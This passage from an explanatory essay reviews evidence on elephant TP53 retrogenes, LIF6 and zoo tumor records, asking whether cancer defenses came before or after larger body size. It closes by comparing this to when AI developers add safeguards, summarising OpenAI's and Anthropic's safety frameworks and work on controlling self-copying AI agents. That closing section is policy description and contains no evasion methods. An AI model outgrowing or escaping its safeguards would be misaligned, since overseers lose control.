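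Retrogene 12 can also help date the effect more closely. A mobile element next to it seems to switch it on. Nunney looked for that element near the other copies and found it only in the group numbered 7 to 19, which originated about 25 million years ago by Sulak's dates, and not in the first few duplicates. The element's presence was not enough at first, because a reconstruction of its original sequence failed to switch on a test gene in elephant cells, while the versions now found in the two elephant species succeeded.

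If retrogene 12 depends on this switch, its effect on cancer can hardly be much older than 25 million years. Vazquez and Lynch estimate that the ancestor of elephants and mastodons already weighed about four tons by then. The best-supported effect of any TP53 copy would therefore have come too late to allow the growth from a small ancestor, though it may have helped the lineage stay large or live longer. However, an older copy could have worked through a different switch, because cells also transcribe trace amounts of a few other retrogenes, some of which lack this one.

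### When p53 gained control of LIF6

Elephants have a second, related defense, the gene LIF6. It is one of several duplicates of LIF, a gene involved in reproduction, and it probably didn't work when it first appeared. Vazquez, Lynch and colleagues described in a 2018 *Cell Reports* paper how it later became functional. Quanta Magazine's *A Zombie Gene Protects Elephants From Cancer* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the work, explained that the duplicates all lack the DNA sequence that turns on the original gene. However, the researchers found a site where p53 attaches a few thousand bases from LIF6. After DNA damage, p53 turns on LIF6, and the resulting protein kills the cell by making holes in its mitochondria, which supply it with energy. Elephant cells were less likely to destroy themselves when the researchers blocked LIF6.

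News reports give different dates for the return of LIF6 to function. Quanta Magazine puts it at about 30 million years ago, while Science News' *A resurrected gene may protect elephants from cancer* puts it at roughly 59 million. According to an extract posted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2018), LIF6 appeared about 59 million years ago as a broken gene and came back into use later, which may explain the difference. The copy would then date to about 59 million years ago and its return to function to about 30 million. Mastodons and mammoths also had LIF6 (The New York Times, 2018), so the gene, though not necessarily the switch that turns it on, was present in an ancestor they shared with elephants about 26 million years ago.

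A revival 30 million years ago would have happened while proboscideans were growing large. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Stearns told Quanta Magazine that the timing "supports, but does not prove" that the revived gene was a precondition for large size. That seems right, though it may overstate the support, since a molecular date of this kind could easily be wrong by several million years in either direction.

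LIF6 is in one way better evidence than the TP53 retrogenes, because selection has probably preserved it. It has not collected random mutations as the other LIF duplicates have. It also responds to the original p53 and not to the retrogenes, so elephants could have gained the defense LIF6 provides even if all 19 retrogenes were useless.

### Whether TP53's regulators duplicated first

Extra p53 can harm an animal, as it did in the mice with shortened lives and failing sperm. Vazquez and Lynch suggest that elephants avoided this harm because genes that regulate TP53 had already duplicated. In their results, the regulators STK11 and GTF2F1 duplicated in the common ancestor of hyraxes, sea cows and elephants. TP53 and another regulator, BRD7, duplicated on the next branch, which sea cows and elephants share.

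Their discussion section gives a different sequence, in which STK11, BRD7 and a third gene, SIAH1, duplicated before TP53, which duplicated on the branch leading only to elephants. Neither version fits the finding by Sulak and colleagues that hyraxes also have a TP53 retrogene. That finding puts the first retrogene on the same branch as the STK11 duplicate, so a family tree cannot show which came first. STK11 did duplicate before the TP53 copies multiplied, as did many other genes.

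Elephants may not have needed a regulator to keep the extra TP53 copies in check before those copies spread. Sulak and colleagues point out that the first retrogene probably had no working promoter and had already acquired a premature stop codon before it multiplied. A silent, broken copy does no harm, so it could spread unregulated.

### The case for chance

Nunney uses that same stop signal to argue that natural selection had little to do with the 19 copies. The elephant's p53 protein has 390 amino acids. Small deletions in the retrogene shifted the reading of its code, which scrambled everything after the shift. One such deletion, which hyraxes share, left about 59% of the protein intact. Another, which neither hyraxes nor manatees have, reduced this to 157 amino acids, or 40%. All 19 elephant copies inherited this second deletion, so it must have happened before the first duplication.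 Selection for more working copies of the full p53 protein therefore cannot explain the expansion. Fourteen of the 19 copies now match p53 for 88 amino acids or fewer, and none has a complete DNA-binding region.

Nunney then compared the rates of protein-altering and silent mutations. In a gene that no longer functions, the two rates are equal, so their ratio is 1. In the first 88 positions, the part of the copies most likely to be functional, the ratio was 1.20, which is not significantly different from 1. Two positions showed signs of positive selection, but Nunney dismissed them as false positives because the signal was just as strong in the stretch beyond the ancestral stop signal, which cells cannot have used to make p53.

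This is good evidence that selection did not preserve the copies as a group, but weaker evidence about any single copy. The 88 positions changed about 143 times across 35 branches of the copies' tree, or about four changes per branch. With so few changes per branch, the test would probably have missed selection that protected retrogene 12 alone for the past few million years.

The number of copies also needs no special explanation. If a mutation makes no difference to fitness, it becomes universal in a species at the same rate as it arises. Suppose each retrogene gives rise to a lasting new copy at a rate *r* per year. Two copies then produce new ones twice as fast as one, and the expected number after *t* years grows exponentially:

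n = e^(rt)

From the slope of Sulak's curve, Nunney estimated *r* at 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or roughly one duplication per million generations if a generation lasts 25 years. Over 64 million years, this gives

n = e^(4.6 × 10⁻⁸ × 64,000,000) = e^2.94 ≈ 19

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rate was estimated from the same copy counts it is used to predict. Copy number also varies widely by chance. With an average of 19, about 95% of lineages would end up with between 1 and 69 copies, so almost any total would have fitted. The calculation does show that having 19 copies is not evidence of selection.

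The table compares the average that drift predicts with the numbers that Sulak and colleagues inferred.

| Time | Retrogenes expected from drift | Retrogenes inferred by Sulak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million years ago | 1 | 1 |
| 40 million years ago | 3 | 1, about to multiply |
| 25 million years ago | 6 | 3 to 8 |
| Today (African elephant) | 19 | 19 |

At this rate, a single TP53 copy would take 22 million years on average to duplicate. The wait would exceed 25 million years about a third of the time and 10 million years about two thirds of the time, so either estimate of the gap before the second copy is consistent with drift.

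The forest elephant is a more interesting test because its size and copy number seem to have moved in opposite directions. It became smaller after its lineage separated from the savanna elephant's, so if copy number followed body size, it should have stopped gaining retrogenes. Nunney cites an estimate by Tollis and colleagues that it has more than 20, and interprets this as continued accumulation by drift. Under the model, a lineage with 19 copies gains a new one about every 1.1 million years, regardless of body size. Still, the difference between 19 and "more than 20" is small enough that differences in genome quality could explain it.

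A better mastodon genome would be more informative. Drift should have kept adding TP53 copies in the mastodon lineage after it split from the elephants, reaching an average of about 19 by the time the sampled animal lived. A complete count near three would be hard to reconcile with a steady rate, but it wouldn't rule one out, because the outcomes vary widely.

Nunney and Sulak's team disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sulak and colleagues wrote that the number of copies may have risen neutrally, with selection preserving only a few working ones. Nunney allows that selection may have favored one or a few. In both accounts, most of the 19 copies are irrelevant to cancer. They still disagree about whether a heavily truncated copy could have been beneficial enough for selection to preserve.

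### What a truncated copy can do

Nunney doubted it because the retrogenes seemed to act only by helping the original p53, so they would become useless once a tumor disabled TP53.

The truncated proteins might protect p53 in one of two ways. Mdm2, the protein that normally triggers the breakdown of p53, might bind to them instead, or they might pair with p53 and shield it from Mdm2. Sulak and colleagues found that the protein from retrogene 12 bound to p53 but not to Mdm2, which supports the second explanation. Padariya and colleagues (2022) concluded from computer models and binding tests that some of the elephant's p53 variants escape control by Mdm2. These variants could stay active while Mdm2 suppresses ordinary p53.

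Preston, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria*, found a third possibility that answers Nunney's objection more directly. Their retrogene 9 is Sulak's number 12. They put it into human bone cancer cells from which they had removed TP53, and the cells still destroyed themselves. The truncated protein traveled to the mitochondria, where it attached to Bax, a protein that starts the process of cell death. When the team anchored the truncated protein to the cell's outer membrane instead, cell death largely stopped. So at least one copy can act without the original gene, as an independent suppressor would have to.

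It is unclear whether the protein has this effect in elephants, because the experiment forced human cells to make it and elephants seem to produce little of it. In Sulak's tissue samples, about 115 RNA fragments could be traced uniquely to this retrogene, compared with about 3,000 for TP53.

The experiment also provides no evidence that selection improved the copy. Human p53 cut off at the same point killed cancer cells about as well, so the ability comes from the front half of the protein and did not have to evolve in elephants. A retrogene that spread by chance could have had this ability as soon as a nearby sequence activated it. The result is therefore surprisingly compatible with Nunney's finding that the copies evolve like nonfunctional genes. Preston and colleagues leave open whether the copies multiplied randomly or under selection.

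More recent work has not settled the matter. A 2026 review, *The p53 Super-Hub Architecture*, still takes the adaptive view that Nunney disputes, grouping the elephant's retrogenes with the super p53 mice as successful ways of adjusting p53.

### Heat instead of cancer

The copies could also have spread for a reason unrelated to tumors. p53 responds to many kinds of stress, and a 2021 review, *Lifespan Extension in Long-Lived Vertebrates Rooted in Ecological Adaptation*, raised the possibility that the elephant's duplicates help with metabolism or temperature control. In 2023, the zoologist Fritz Vollrath suggested that the extra copies protect developing sperm from heat damage to their DNA. Sperm production is sensitive to heat, and most male mammals keep their testes outside the body cavity, where it is cooler, but elephants keep theirs inside.

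*Thermal stress, p53 structures and learning from elephants* (2024), co-authored by Vollrath, gives this some molecular support. Its model, which the team checked by experiment, indicates that some of the elephant's p53 copies escape Mdm2 under heat stress. This shows a response to heat, but not that the response protects sperm or caused the copies to spread. The first thing to establish is whether the retrogenes are active in the testes, and Sulak's samples cannot show this because they came from skin, fat, placenta and blood.

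There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. Hyraxes and manatees also have internal testes but have only one TP53 retrogene, and in mice, large amounts of extra p53 killed most of the developing sperm. The mouse result doesn't rule out the explanation, because removing damaged sperm cells might be the benefit, provided enough healthy ones survive.

The heat-protection proposal predicts the same timing as the cancer hypothesis. Large animals have less surface for their volume and shed heat more slowly, so the need for protection from heat would also have grown with body size. The copies would have multiplied as elephants grew larger, and any effect on cancer would have been co-opted from their role in heat protection.

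### What one lineage can show about order

Selection against cancer, selection against heat damage and drift alone would all predict that TP53 copy number rises with body size, so a correlation between the two can't distinguish these explanations. Almost anything else that increased over the same period, such as the width of the Atlantic Ocean, would also correlate with the elephants' body size.

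TP53 copies do not seem to follow body size in other lineages, which makes the elephant correlation less persuasive. Among the 61 genomes that Sulak and colleagues searched, those of the minke and bowhead whales had the single original gene and no retrogenes, while some bats and rodents and a small tenrec had retrogenes. The manatee, which averages 467 kg, has one retrogene, the same as the 3 kg hyrax. Other large animals may have evolved other defenses, so this does not rule out a role for the copies in elephants, but the elephant correlation is a single observation.

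Dates can still establish the order of two events if the gap between them is larger than the dating errors, but it may not be early in the elephants' history. In Vazquez and Lynch's reconstruction, the ancestor of elephants and sea cows weighed about 300 kg, well before the TP53 copies began to multiply. If so, the early growth came first. But Nunney, citing fossil evidence, estimates that the founder of the elephant lineage was about the size of a hyrax. In that case, the growth to 300 kg happened later, perhaps while the first duplicates were appearing, and the order is again uncertain.

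By about 25 million years ago, the elephants' ancestors weighed several tons and had at most eight TP53 retrogenes. At least 11 of the 19 retrogenes therefore arrived later and cannot have been a precondition for reaching that size, unless copies have overwritten one another and made old duplications look young. One of the earlier copies might have been a precondition, but it would have needed a working switch to turn it on millions of years before the only known one appeared.

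## Cancer records and the speed of body-size evolution

In elephants, extra TP53 copies, a possible defense against cancer, accumulated as body size increased, but this is only one lineage. Zoo pathologists' tumor records allow a broader comparison because they cover hundreds of species whose ancestors changed size at very different speeds. Butler et al. found that birds and mammals whose ancestors went through more size change get less cancer for their size. If defenses usually lagged behind growth, species whose ancestors rapidly evolved larger bodies should instead get more cancer than other species of their size.

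Unlike gene counts, this finding concerns actual tumors. It is weaker evidence about the order of events than it first seems, because the measure of past size change does not distinguish increases from decreases or show when they happened.

### Counting tumors in 263 species

The records come from *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), for which Zachary Compton and colleagues gathered 16,049 reports of necropsies (animal autopsies) covering 292 species. According to the paper's preprint, the reports came from 99 zoos, aquariums and similar institutions, and the team left out newborns, which die in large numbers in many species. Butler et al. matched these records with body sizes for 263 species: 90 mammals, 79 birds, 63 lizards and snakes, and 31 amphibians.

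Most earlier studies calculated the share of each species' animals that had tumors, then tested whether that share rose with body size. Lynch explains that the usual regression methods handle such data badly because they assume values scatter symmetrically around an average, whereas a share cannot fall below zero, and in small samples of zoo animals many shares are at or near zero. A share also doesn't show how many animals it is based on. Two animals with tumors out of 20 and 20 out of 200 both give 10%, but the larger sample gives a far more reliable estimate.

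Butler et al. instead modeled the number of animals with tumors, using Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. The fuller of their two models has this form:

expected malignancies = B × n^a × M^b × R^c

- n is the number of necropsies for the species.
- M is its body mass.
- R is its pathwise rate, the total size change its ancestors went through.
- B is a baseline that differs between birds and mammals.

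The regression estimates the exponents a, b and c. It also accounts for the tendency of close relatives to share an unusually high or low cancer rate.

Before the main analysis, Butler et al. removed 11 species whose tumor counts were far from the model's predictions. The five birds and mammals among them were the budgerigar, the red junglefowl, the ferret, the brown rat and an African hedgehog. All five are small, and some have high cancer rates. Ferrets had tumors in 63% of necropsies. Removing small animals with many tumors tends to make cancer rise more steeply with mass. Butler et al. got qualitatively similar results when they included all 11 species, so the removals probably did not create the trend, though they may have changed its size.

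### Larger species get slightly more cancer

In the model without pathwise rate, malignancies in birds and mammals rose in proportion to body mass raised to the power 0.126 (95% interval 0.029 to 0.221). An animal with 1,000 times the mass of another should therefore have about 2.4 times as many malignancies (1,000^0.126), with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 4.6 times.

Butler et al. used body length instead of mass for amphibians and reptiles because they had too few weight measurements. Malignancies increased with length, with an exponent of 0.403. If mass increases with the cube of length, this is equivalent to an exponent of about 0.13 for mass, almost the same as in birds and mammals.

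Simons interprets the same results as showing that the share of animals with cancer rises from about 2.5% to about 7% as mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. Lynch considers Peto's paradox false only in a strict sense, because large species still get much less cancer than their size predicts. Only this shortfall is relevant to the timing of tumor-suppressor expansion and body-size increase.

A cancer rate that barely changes with body size is consistent with defenses that evolved alongside size, and it is evidence against defenses lagging far behind size in many lineages. It is also consistent with defenses that evolved early, if later increases in size offset the extra protection.

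### What pathwise rate measures

To calculate a pathwise rate, researchers start with a family tree whose branch lengths represent time. They stretch the branches where body size seems to have changed faster than usual and shrink those where it seems to have changed more slowly. A branch of 10 million years with 11 times the usual rate becomes 110 units long. The pathwise rate is the sum of these adjusted lengths from the root of the tree to a living species. Butler et al. calculated it on 10,000 possible versions of the tree and used the median.

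Suppose one lineage evolved at the usual pace for 100 million years, which gives it a pathwise rate of 100. Another kept that pace for 90 million years and evolved at 11 times that pace for the other 10 million, so its pathwise rate is 90 + 110, or 200. The total would be the same whether the burst came early, midway or late, so a pathwise rate cannot show when body size changed, let alone when a defense against cancer evolved.

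In birds and mammals, malignancies decreased as the pathwise rate of body-size evolution increased, with an exponent of −0.811 (−1.463 to −0.213). At equal mass, doubling the pathwise rate reduces the expected number of malignancies by about 43% (14% to 64%), since 2^−0.811 is 0.57. The result for all tumors together was less certain, with an exponent of −0.528 and an interval that just includes zero (−1.022 to 0.017).

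Adding pathwise rate also steepened the estimated rise in malignancy with mass, from 0.126 to 0.158. Butler et al. interpret this as support for better defenses in species with faster size evolution, but it is not separate evidence. Larger species tend to have higher pathwise rates, so the mass-only model had combined the harmful effect of size with the apparently protective effect of past change. Separating two such effects steepens the slope for mass whatever the biological reason.

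The number of independent observations may also be small, because related species share most of their ancestors and therefore most of their pathwise rate. Mass and the number of necropsies explained 44.5% of the variation in tumor counts in birds and mammals, and adding pathwise rate raised this to 68.8%. But when the model included relatedness, adding pathwise rate raised the explained share only from 77.0% to 82.7%. Differences between groups of relatives can therefore account for much of the variation that pathwise rate explains.

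Amphibians and reptiles showed no decrease in cancer as pathwise rate increased. The estimated exponents were positive, at 0.880 for malignancy and 1.297 for all tumors, but neither was statistically significant. The published interval for malignancy, 0.716 to 2.795, excludes zero, which contradicts the reported lack of significance. Its lower limit is probably missing a minus sign. Butler et al. speculate that birds and mammals evolved tighter control of cell growth, while many amphibians and reptiles kept the flexible growth that lets them regrow body parts. Nobody has tested this explanation against the tumor records. A simpler possibility is that 88 species were too few to detect the effect.

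### The 56% figure for the Asian elephant

Butler et al. report that high rates of body-size evolution were associated with a 56% reduction in predicted malignancy in the Asian elephant. For an animal of the elephant's mass, the prediction from the model with mass alone is 56% lower than the prediction from the model that includes pathwise rate, when that rate is set to the value a species would have if its body size had always evolved at the usual pace. For the long-haired fruit bat, which is more than 30,000 times smaller, the mass-only prediction is 12% lower.

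As the paper describes the calculation, another mammal with the elephant's mass would get the same 56%. The figure is therefore not based on a count of elephant tumors and does not measure the strength of any defense. It also looks rough as a comparison of models, because with the published exponents the gap should widen from 12% in the bat to only about 37% in the elephant.

The paper adds that the elephant has the malignancy rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. This doesn't follow from the model either. With an exponent of 0.158, an animal with a tenth of the mass should have about 30% fewer malignancies. A 56% reduction would correspond to an animal with about 1/180 of the elephant's mass.

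In the necropsy records, the Asian elephant had fewer malignancies than expected, but not exceptionally few. The true malignancy rate is uncertain. Compton and colleagues cite two surveys that both found tumors, benign or malignant, in about 41% of Asian elephants, but one found malignancies in 0.4% and the other in 14.6%.

The African elephant may be more informative about timing. Lisa Abegglen, a cancer researcher who has studied both species, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows that larger species do develop more cases of cancer* that African elephants get even fewer tumors than Asian ones. The two species share nearly all their ancestry, so their pathwise rates should be similar. If their cancer rates really differ, the difference arose within about the past eight million years, when both lineages were already large. Defenses would then have kept changing long after the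 main increase in size.

### Three histories with the same result

The researchers and their university have described the finding in ways that imply different orders for size increase and cancer defenses. In the paper, Butler et al. write that changes in body size have "driven" the evolution of better growth control, which puts size increase first. The summary of a talk on the study, *Peto’s legacy is strong, but there is no paradox across terrestrial vertebrates*, describes the lower cancer rate as "permitting" birds and mammals to grow, which puts defenses first. The University of Reading's *Bigger animals get more cancer defying decades old belief* says only that species that became large more rapidly "developed better natural defences" and does not specify the order.

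The data fit all of these descriptions. In the invented example below, each history begins with 100 lineages and ends with the same cancer rates in living species. The example ignores the effect of body mass to keep the arithmetic simple.

| History | Malignancy rates at the start | What happens | Fast growers today | Other lineages today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses evolve alongside growth | 100 lineages at 6% | 20 grow fast, and selection lowers their rate to 4% | 4% | 6% |
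| Well-defended lineages are free to grow | 60 at 4%, 40 at 8% | 20 of the well-defended lineages grow fast | 4% | 6% |
| Poorly defended fast growers die out | 50 at 4%, 50 at 8% | 20 from each group grow fast, and the 20 poorly defended ones go extinct | 4% | 6% |

If lineages that evolved large bodies quickly without strong cancer defenses died out, the survivors' defenses would predate their increase in size, even though larger bodies did not always evolve after defenses. Zoo records include only the surviving lineages. To detect the extinctions, paleontologists would have to show that lineages whose body size increased rapidly died out unusually often, and even then cancer would be only one of many possible causes.

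The hypothesis that defenses evolved alongside body size needs an extra assumption to explain this result. If selection matched each lineage's defenses to its size, two species of equal mass should have equal cancer rates, however much their sizes had changed in the past. A lower rate in the species with more past change means that its defenses exceeded what its size required. This could happen if protection comes in whole units, such as one additional gene, as Nunney suggests. It would follow more directly if the lineages that could evolve larger bodies quickly were those with spare protection, and they still have some left. The result therefore slightly favors the view that defenses came first, provided it reflects increases in body size at all.

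Cancer rates in small relatives that split off before body size increased could help distinguish between these histories. But this test would need large samples from pairs of related species, because a few dozen necropsies would not reveal a difference between rates of 4% and 6%.

### Lineages that shrank

The result may not reflect increases in body size, because the pathwise rate also includes decreases. Compton and colleagues raised this objection in 2025, because cancer defenses may lag behind a change in size in either direction. The table shows three hypothetical species that all weigh 10 kg today.

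| Lineage | Mass 20 million years ago | Mass 10 million years ago | Pathwise rate | Cancer rate expected if defenses lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 10 kg | 10 kg | Low | Average |
| Growing | 0.1 kg | 1 kg | High | Above average |
| Shrinking | 1,000 kg | 100 kg | High | Below average |

If the data contained enough shrinking lineages, malignancy would fall as pathwise rate increased, even if every growing lineage had a higher cancer rate. The published trend would then not rule out a lag between body-size increase and tumor-suppressor expansion.

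Butler et al. found that larger species have higher pathwise rates on average, which suggests that growth contributed more to those rates than shrinking did. But the cancer result depends on comparing species of equal mass, and a small species with an unusually high pathwise rate may well have had large ancestors. The general trend toward growth therefore does not show whether growth or shrinkage accounts for the cancer result. Researchers could test this by splitting each pathwise rate into growth and shrinkage and estimating a separate effect for each. Doing this well would require fossils, because a lineage that grew and then shrank back may look unchanged in a tree of living species.

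How long leftover defenses can last is uncertain. *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences* (Erten, Tollis and Kokko, 2025) models the lineage from dinosaurs to birds. In its simulations, body mass falls from about 221 kg to 0.8 kg between 240 and 163 million years ago and then stays constant. Mutations can strengthen or weaken defenses. Stronger defenses lengthen life but slow reproduction.

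When relevant mutations were common and defenses reduced fitness substantially, the small birds lost much of their ancestors' protection. When such mutations were rare, birds could still have defenses as strong as their dinosaur ancestors' today, more than 160 million years after the shrinking ended. Flight could also preserve strong defenses, because animals that escape predators live longer and so benefit more from resisting cancer. Erten and colleagues consider the loss of protection more likely at realistic mutation rates, unless other effects of the mutations prevent it.

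The shrinkage of birds' dinosaur ancestors might help explain why birds as a group get relatively little cancer, but it cannot explain the trend among birds, since they all share that history. Bird or mammal lineages that shrank later could still have produced the trend with pathwise rate.

### Malignant tumors but not benign ones

The first study had combined benign and malignant tumors in its count of neoplasia. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Divergent evolutionary dynamics of benign and malignant tumors*, separated them by subtracting the number of malignancies from the number of all tumors. Both kinds became more common with body mass, but only malignant tumors became clearly less common with pathwise rate:

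| Tumors in birds and mammals | Exponent for mass | Exponent for pathwise rate | 95% interval for pathwise rate | Effect of doubling pathwise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 0.172 | −0.944 | −1.590 to −0.301 | 48% fewer |
| Benign | 0.140 | −0.210 | −0.760 to 0.356 | 14% fewer, not significant |

Butler and colleagues suggest that selection favored defenses against malignant tumors because benign ones rarely kill. These defenses might act late, for instance by stopping a tumor from spreading, and leave early tumor growth unchanged. That pattern would be some evidence that cancer itself caused the defenses to evolve, because a defense such as slower cell division that evolved for another reason should reduce both kinds of tumor.

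The contrast between benign and malignant tumors is less certain than it looks in the table. The intervals overlap, so the real effects could be similar. The benign figure was also calculated by subtraction, so it is sensitive to how pathologists classified borderline tumors. Even if selection by cancer produced the defenses, it could have happened in small, long-lived ancestors, before the lineage's body size increased.

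The follow-up also found that malignant and benign tumors were more common in birds whose lineages had split into new species faster, but it found no such association in mammals. This finding does not clearly indicate whether tumor-suppressor expansion or body-size increase came first, but it shows how many features of a lineage's past can correlate with its cancer rate.

### Sudden shifts and long stability

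Compton's team approached the history of cancer rates differently in *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates*. They asked which of three models best described how cancer rates vary across the family tree. One model assumes random drift at a steady pace, and another assumes rapid early change that slows down. In the third, known as the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model, a trait also drifts but tends to return to a preferred value:

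expected change per unit of time = α(θ − x)

Here x is the present cancer rate, θ is the rate that selection favors, and α is the strength of the pull toward it. This model fitted best for both neoplasia and malignancy. The team concluded that cancer susceptibility had shifted suddenly, and that selection had kept it stable for a long period after each shift.

If selection held cancer rates near an optimal value while body mass changed a thousandfold, defenses must have kept up with size, with lags that were short compared with the life of a lineage. Sudden shifts would also fit Nunney's expectation that protection increases in whole units. But fitting these models does not show whether the shifts occurred on branches where bodies were growing, shrinking or staying the same size.

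Small samples can also make this model fit well when the underlying rates are not stable. If two sister species have the same true cancer rate of 5%, a sample of 20 animals from each could easily include no tumors in one species and two in the other. This difference looks like rapid change between close relatives. A model with a strong pull explains that pattern better than a steady-drift model does, because the pull erases the resemblance that relatives inherit from their common ancestor.

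Later results do not remove this doubt. *Life history traits and cancer prevalence in birds* also found that the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model fitted best, and *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) found the same in 49 of 56 comparisons with an alternative. But these studies used many of the same records, so they do not independently confirm sudden shifts.

### The dispute over the statistics

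In February 2026, Compton, Boddy and colleagues reanalyzed the follow-up study's data in *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*. They found no association between pathwise rate and malignancy in either birds or mammals. They also argued that the Poisson model was badly flawed because each predictor adds or subtracts a fixed number of cancers, regardless of how many animals pathologists examined.

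That criticism seems mistaken. In a standard Poisson regression, predictors multiply the expected count, so their proportional effect is the same in small and large samples. With the follow-up's exponent of −0.944, doubling the pathwise rate would reduce 10 expected malignancies to about five and 40 to about 21.

In *Reply to Compton et al*, published the same day, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2026) repeated their analysis with a beta-binomial regression, which models the share of animals with tumors while allowing for the size of each sample. The exponent for pathwise rate and malignancy was −1.031, close to the original −0.944, and the result for benign tumors was again not significant. The main finding therefore holds whether the model uses counts or shares.

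The reply also plausibly attributes the critics' null result to their testing each predictor separately. Suppose one species has 45 times the mass of another and twice its pathwise rate. By the follow-up's estimates, the greater mass raises expected malignancies about 1.9-fold, and the higher pathwise rate cuts them by nearly half. The two species would have about the same cancer rate, so an analysis that ignored mass would find no effect of pathwise rate. The critics also transformed the shares with a formula that statisticians now advise against for such data.

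Butler et al. thus make the stronger statistical argument, but the association appears only after adjusting for mass, and it depends on data from 163 species, often with small samples. Butler et al. also did not answer the objection about direction, which Compton's team had repeated in its 2026 letter. That objection matters more than the choice of regression for determining which change came first.

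### What zoo deaths can show

Most species in these records have few necropsies, with a median of about 41 for mammals and 33 for birds, and a minimum of 20. If a species had a true malignancy rate of 14%, a sample of 20 animals would contain no malignancies about one time in 20. Dujon and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by randomly reassigning the sample sizes among species while keeping each species' share of tumors the same. The rise in malignancy with body mass remained significant in 42 of 50 trials for mammals but in only 8 of 50 for birds.

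They did not test pathwise rate, so their reanalysis neither confirms nor refutes the central result. However, the adjustment for mass depends on the assumption that birds and mammals follow the same trend with mass. Their reanalysis weakens that assumption, because mass had no clear effect on malignancy in birds in their models.

Dujon and colleagues also reanalyzed the cancer death records from *Cancer risk across mammals*. In those records, larger mammals were slightly less likely to die of cancer, even though they developed malignant tumors slightly more often. Natural selection acts on deaths and lost offspring, so cancer deaths may be a better guide to evolved defenses than tumor rates. Large animals might tolerate tumors that would kill small ones, or their defenses might act mainly against lethal cancers. Zoos may also give elephants better medical care than they give mice, which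 could explain the difference.

Age at death is another possible source of error. Butler et al. had enough recorded ages for only 12 bird and 49 mammal species. Age at death did not significantly predict malignancy in these species, whether or not the model included pathwise rate. Maximum lifespan, which was available for more species, did not significantly predict malignancy either.

These checks reduce the concern but do not remove it. An age of 14 is young for an elephant but near the limit for a rock hyrax, so age as a fraction of the species' normal lifespan would be the most useful measure. Zoo animals also often outlive their wild relatives, especially in short-lived species. Many of their tumors may therefore appear at ages that few of their wild ancestors reached, when selection had little chance to favor better defenses. However, unless captivity affects species with high and low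 pathwise rates differently, it is more likely to obscure the trend than create it.

### From tumor rates to genes

The same group has begun to look for the genes behind the differences in cancer rates. Butler, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect genomic effects shape cancer risk across species*, compared 14,189 genes in 66 mammals and 43 birds. For each gene, they added up the protein-altering changes from the root of the tree to each living species, much as they had added up changes in body size. The amount of change was associated with tumor rates in 3,206 genes, and in 2,666 of these, more change was associated with fewer tumors. *The Vertebrate Genomes Project Phase I* reports a similar pattern for known cancer genes in the same number of birds and mammals, where 125 of 149 significant associations were with fewer tumors.

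The excess is weaker evidence than it appears, because the thousands of genes share one family tree and one set of tumor records and so are not independent observations. Large animals usually have small populations, in which slightly harmful mutations spread more easily. Proteins can therefore change faster across the whole genome without any selection for cancer defense. A single difference of this kind between groups of species could produce hundreds of associations.

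Butler and colleagues conclude that most of the genes linked to fewer tumors acted through body size or traits that go with it. This is hard to reconcile with their choice of only genes whose association with tumors remained after adjusting for size. That adjustment should have removed the association for any gene that affected tumors only through size. The analysis also cannot date the changes, because it counts a mutation equally whether it spread before or after a lineage's body size increased.

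## Should AI safeguards come before, with or after increases in capability?

AI developers also have to choose when to add safeguards as each generation of models becomes more capable. They can prepare safeguards before a new ability appears, build them alongside it, or add them after something has gone wrong. No published work appears to draw lessons for this choice from the cancer defenses of large animals. The comparison is only an analogy, and no specialist in either field has tested it.

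Some authors borrow ideas from cancer, or from evolution more generally. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, treats cancer as a breakdown of the body's controls on reproduction and proposes comparable controls for AI agents that copy themselves. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (2025) discusses engineering ideas drawn from the way cancer cells stop working as part of a collective. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, recommends layering several imperfect safeguards against the effects of competition among AI systems. These works examine how controls fail or hold, but none of them draws on the order in which animals gained size and defenses.

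### What developers' rules require

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has described the logic shared by several AI developers' published safety frameworks. A developer names in advance the abilities that would be intolerably risky without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It then tests new models for those abilities.

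OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model still under development reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

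These rules require safeguards before a model is released, which is after it gains the capability. A model with a High capability can exist inside the company while engineers are still working on its safeguards. Even the Critical rule takes effect when a model reaches the threshold, so the model can have the capability for a time without the required protection. A developer can close that gap only by forecasting the capability and preparing safeguards before it arrives.

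OpenAI started tightening security for a model called Astra more than three weeks before it was sure the model had reached a Critical level of hacking ability, though not before the model had that ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, the company announced it could not rule out that level. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the threshold.

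In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. The third version, from February 2026, drops the unconditional promise to pause alone. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reasoning is that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace of development.

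### Safeguards added after incidents

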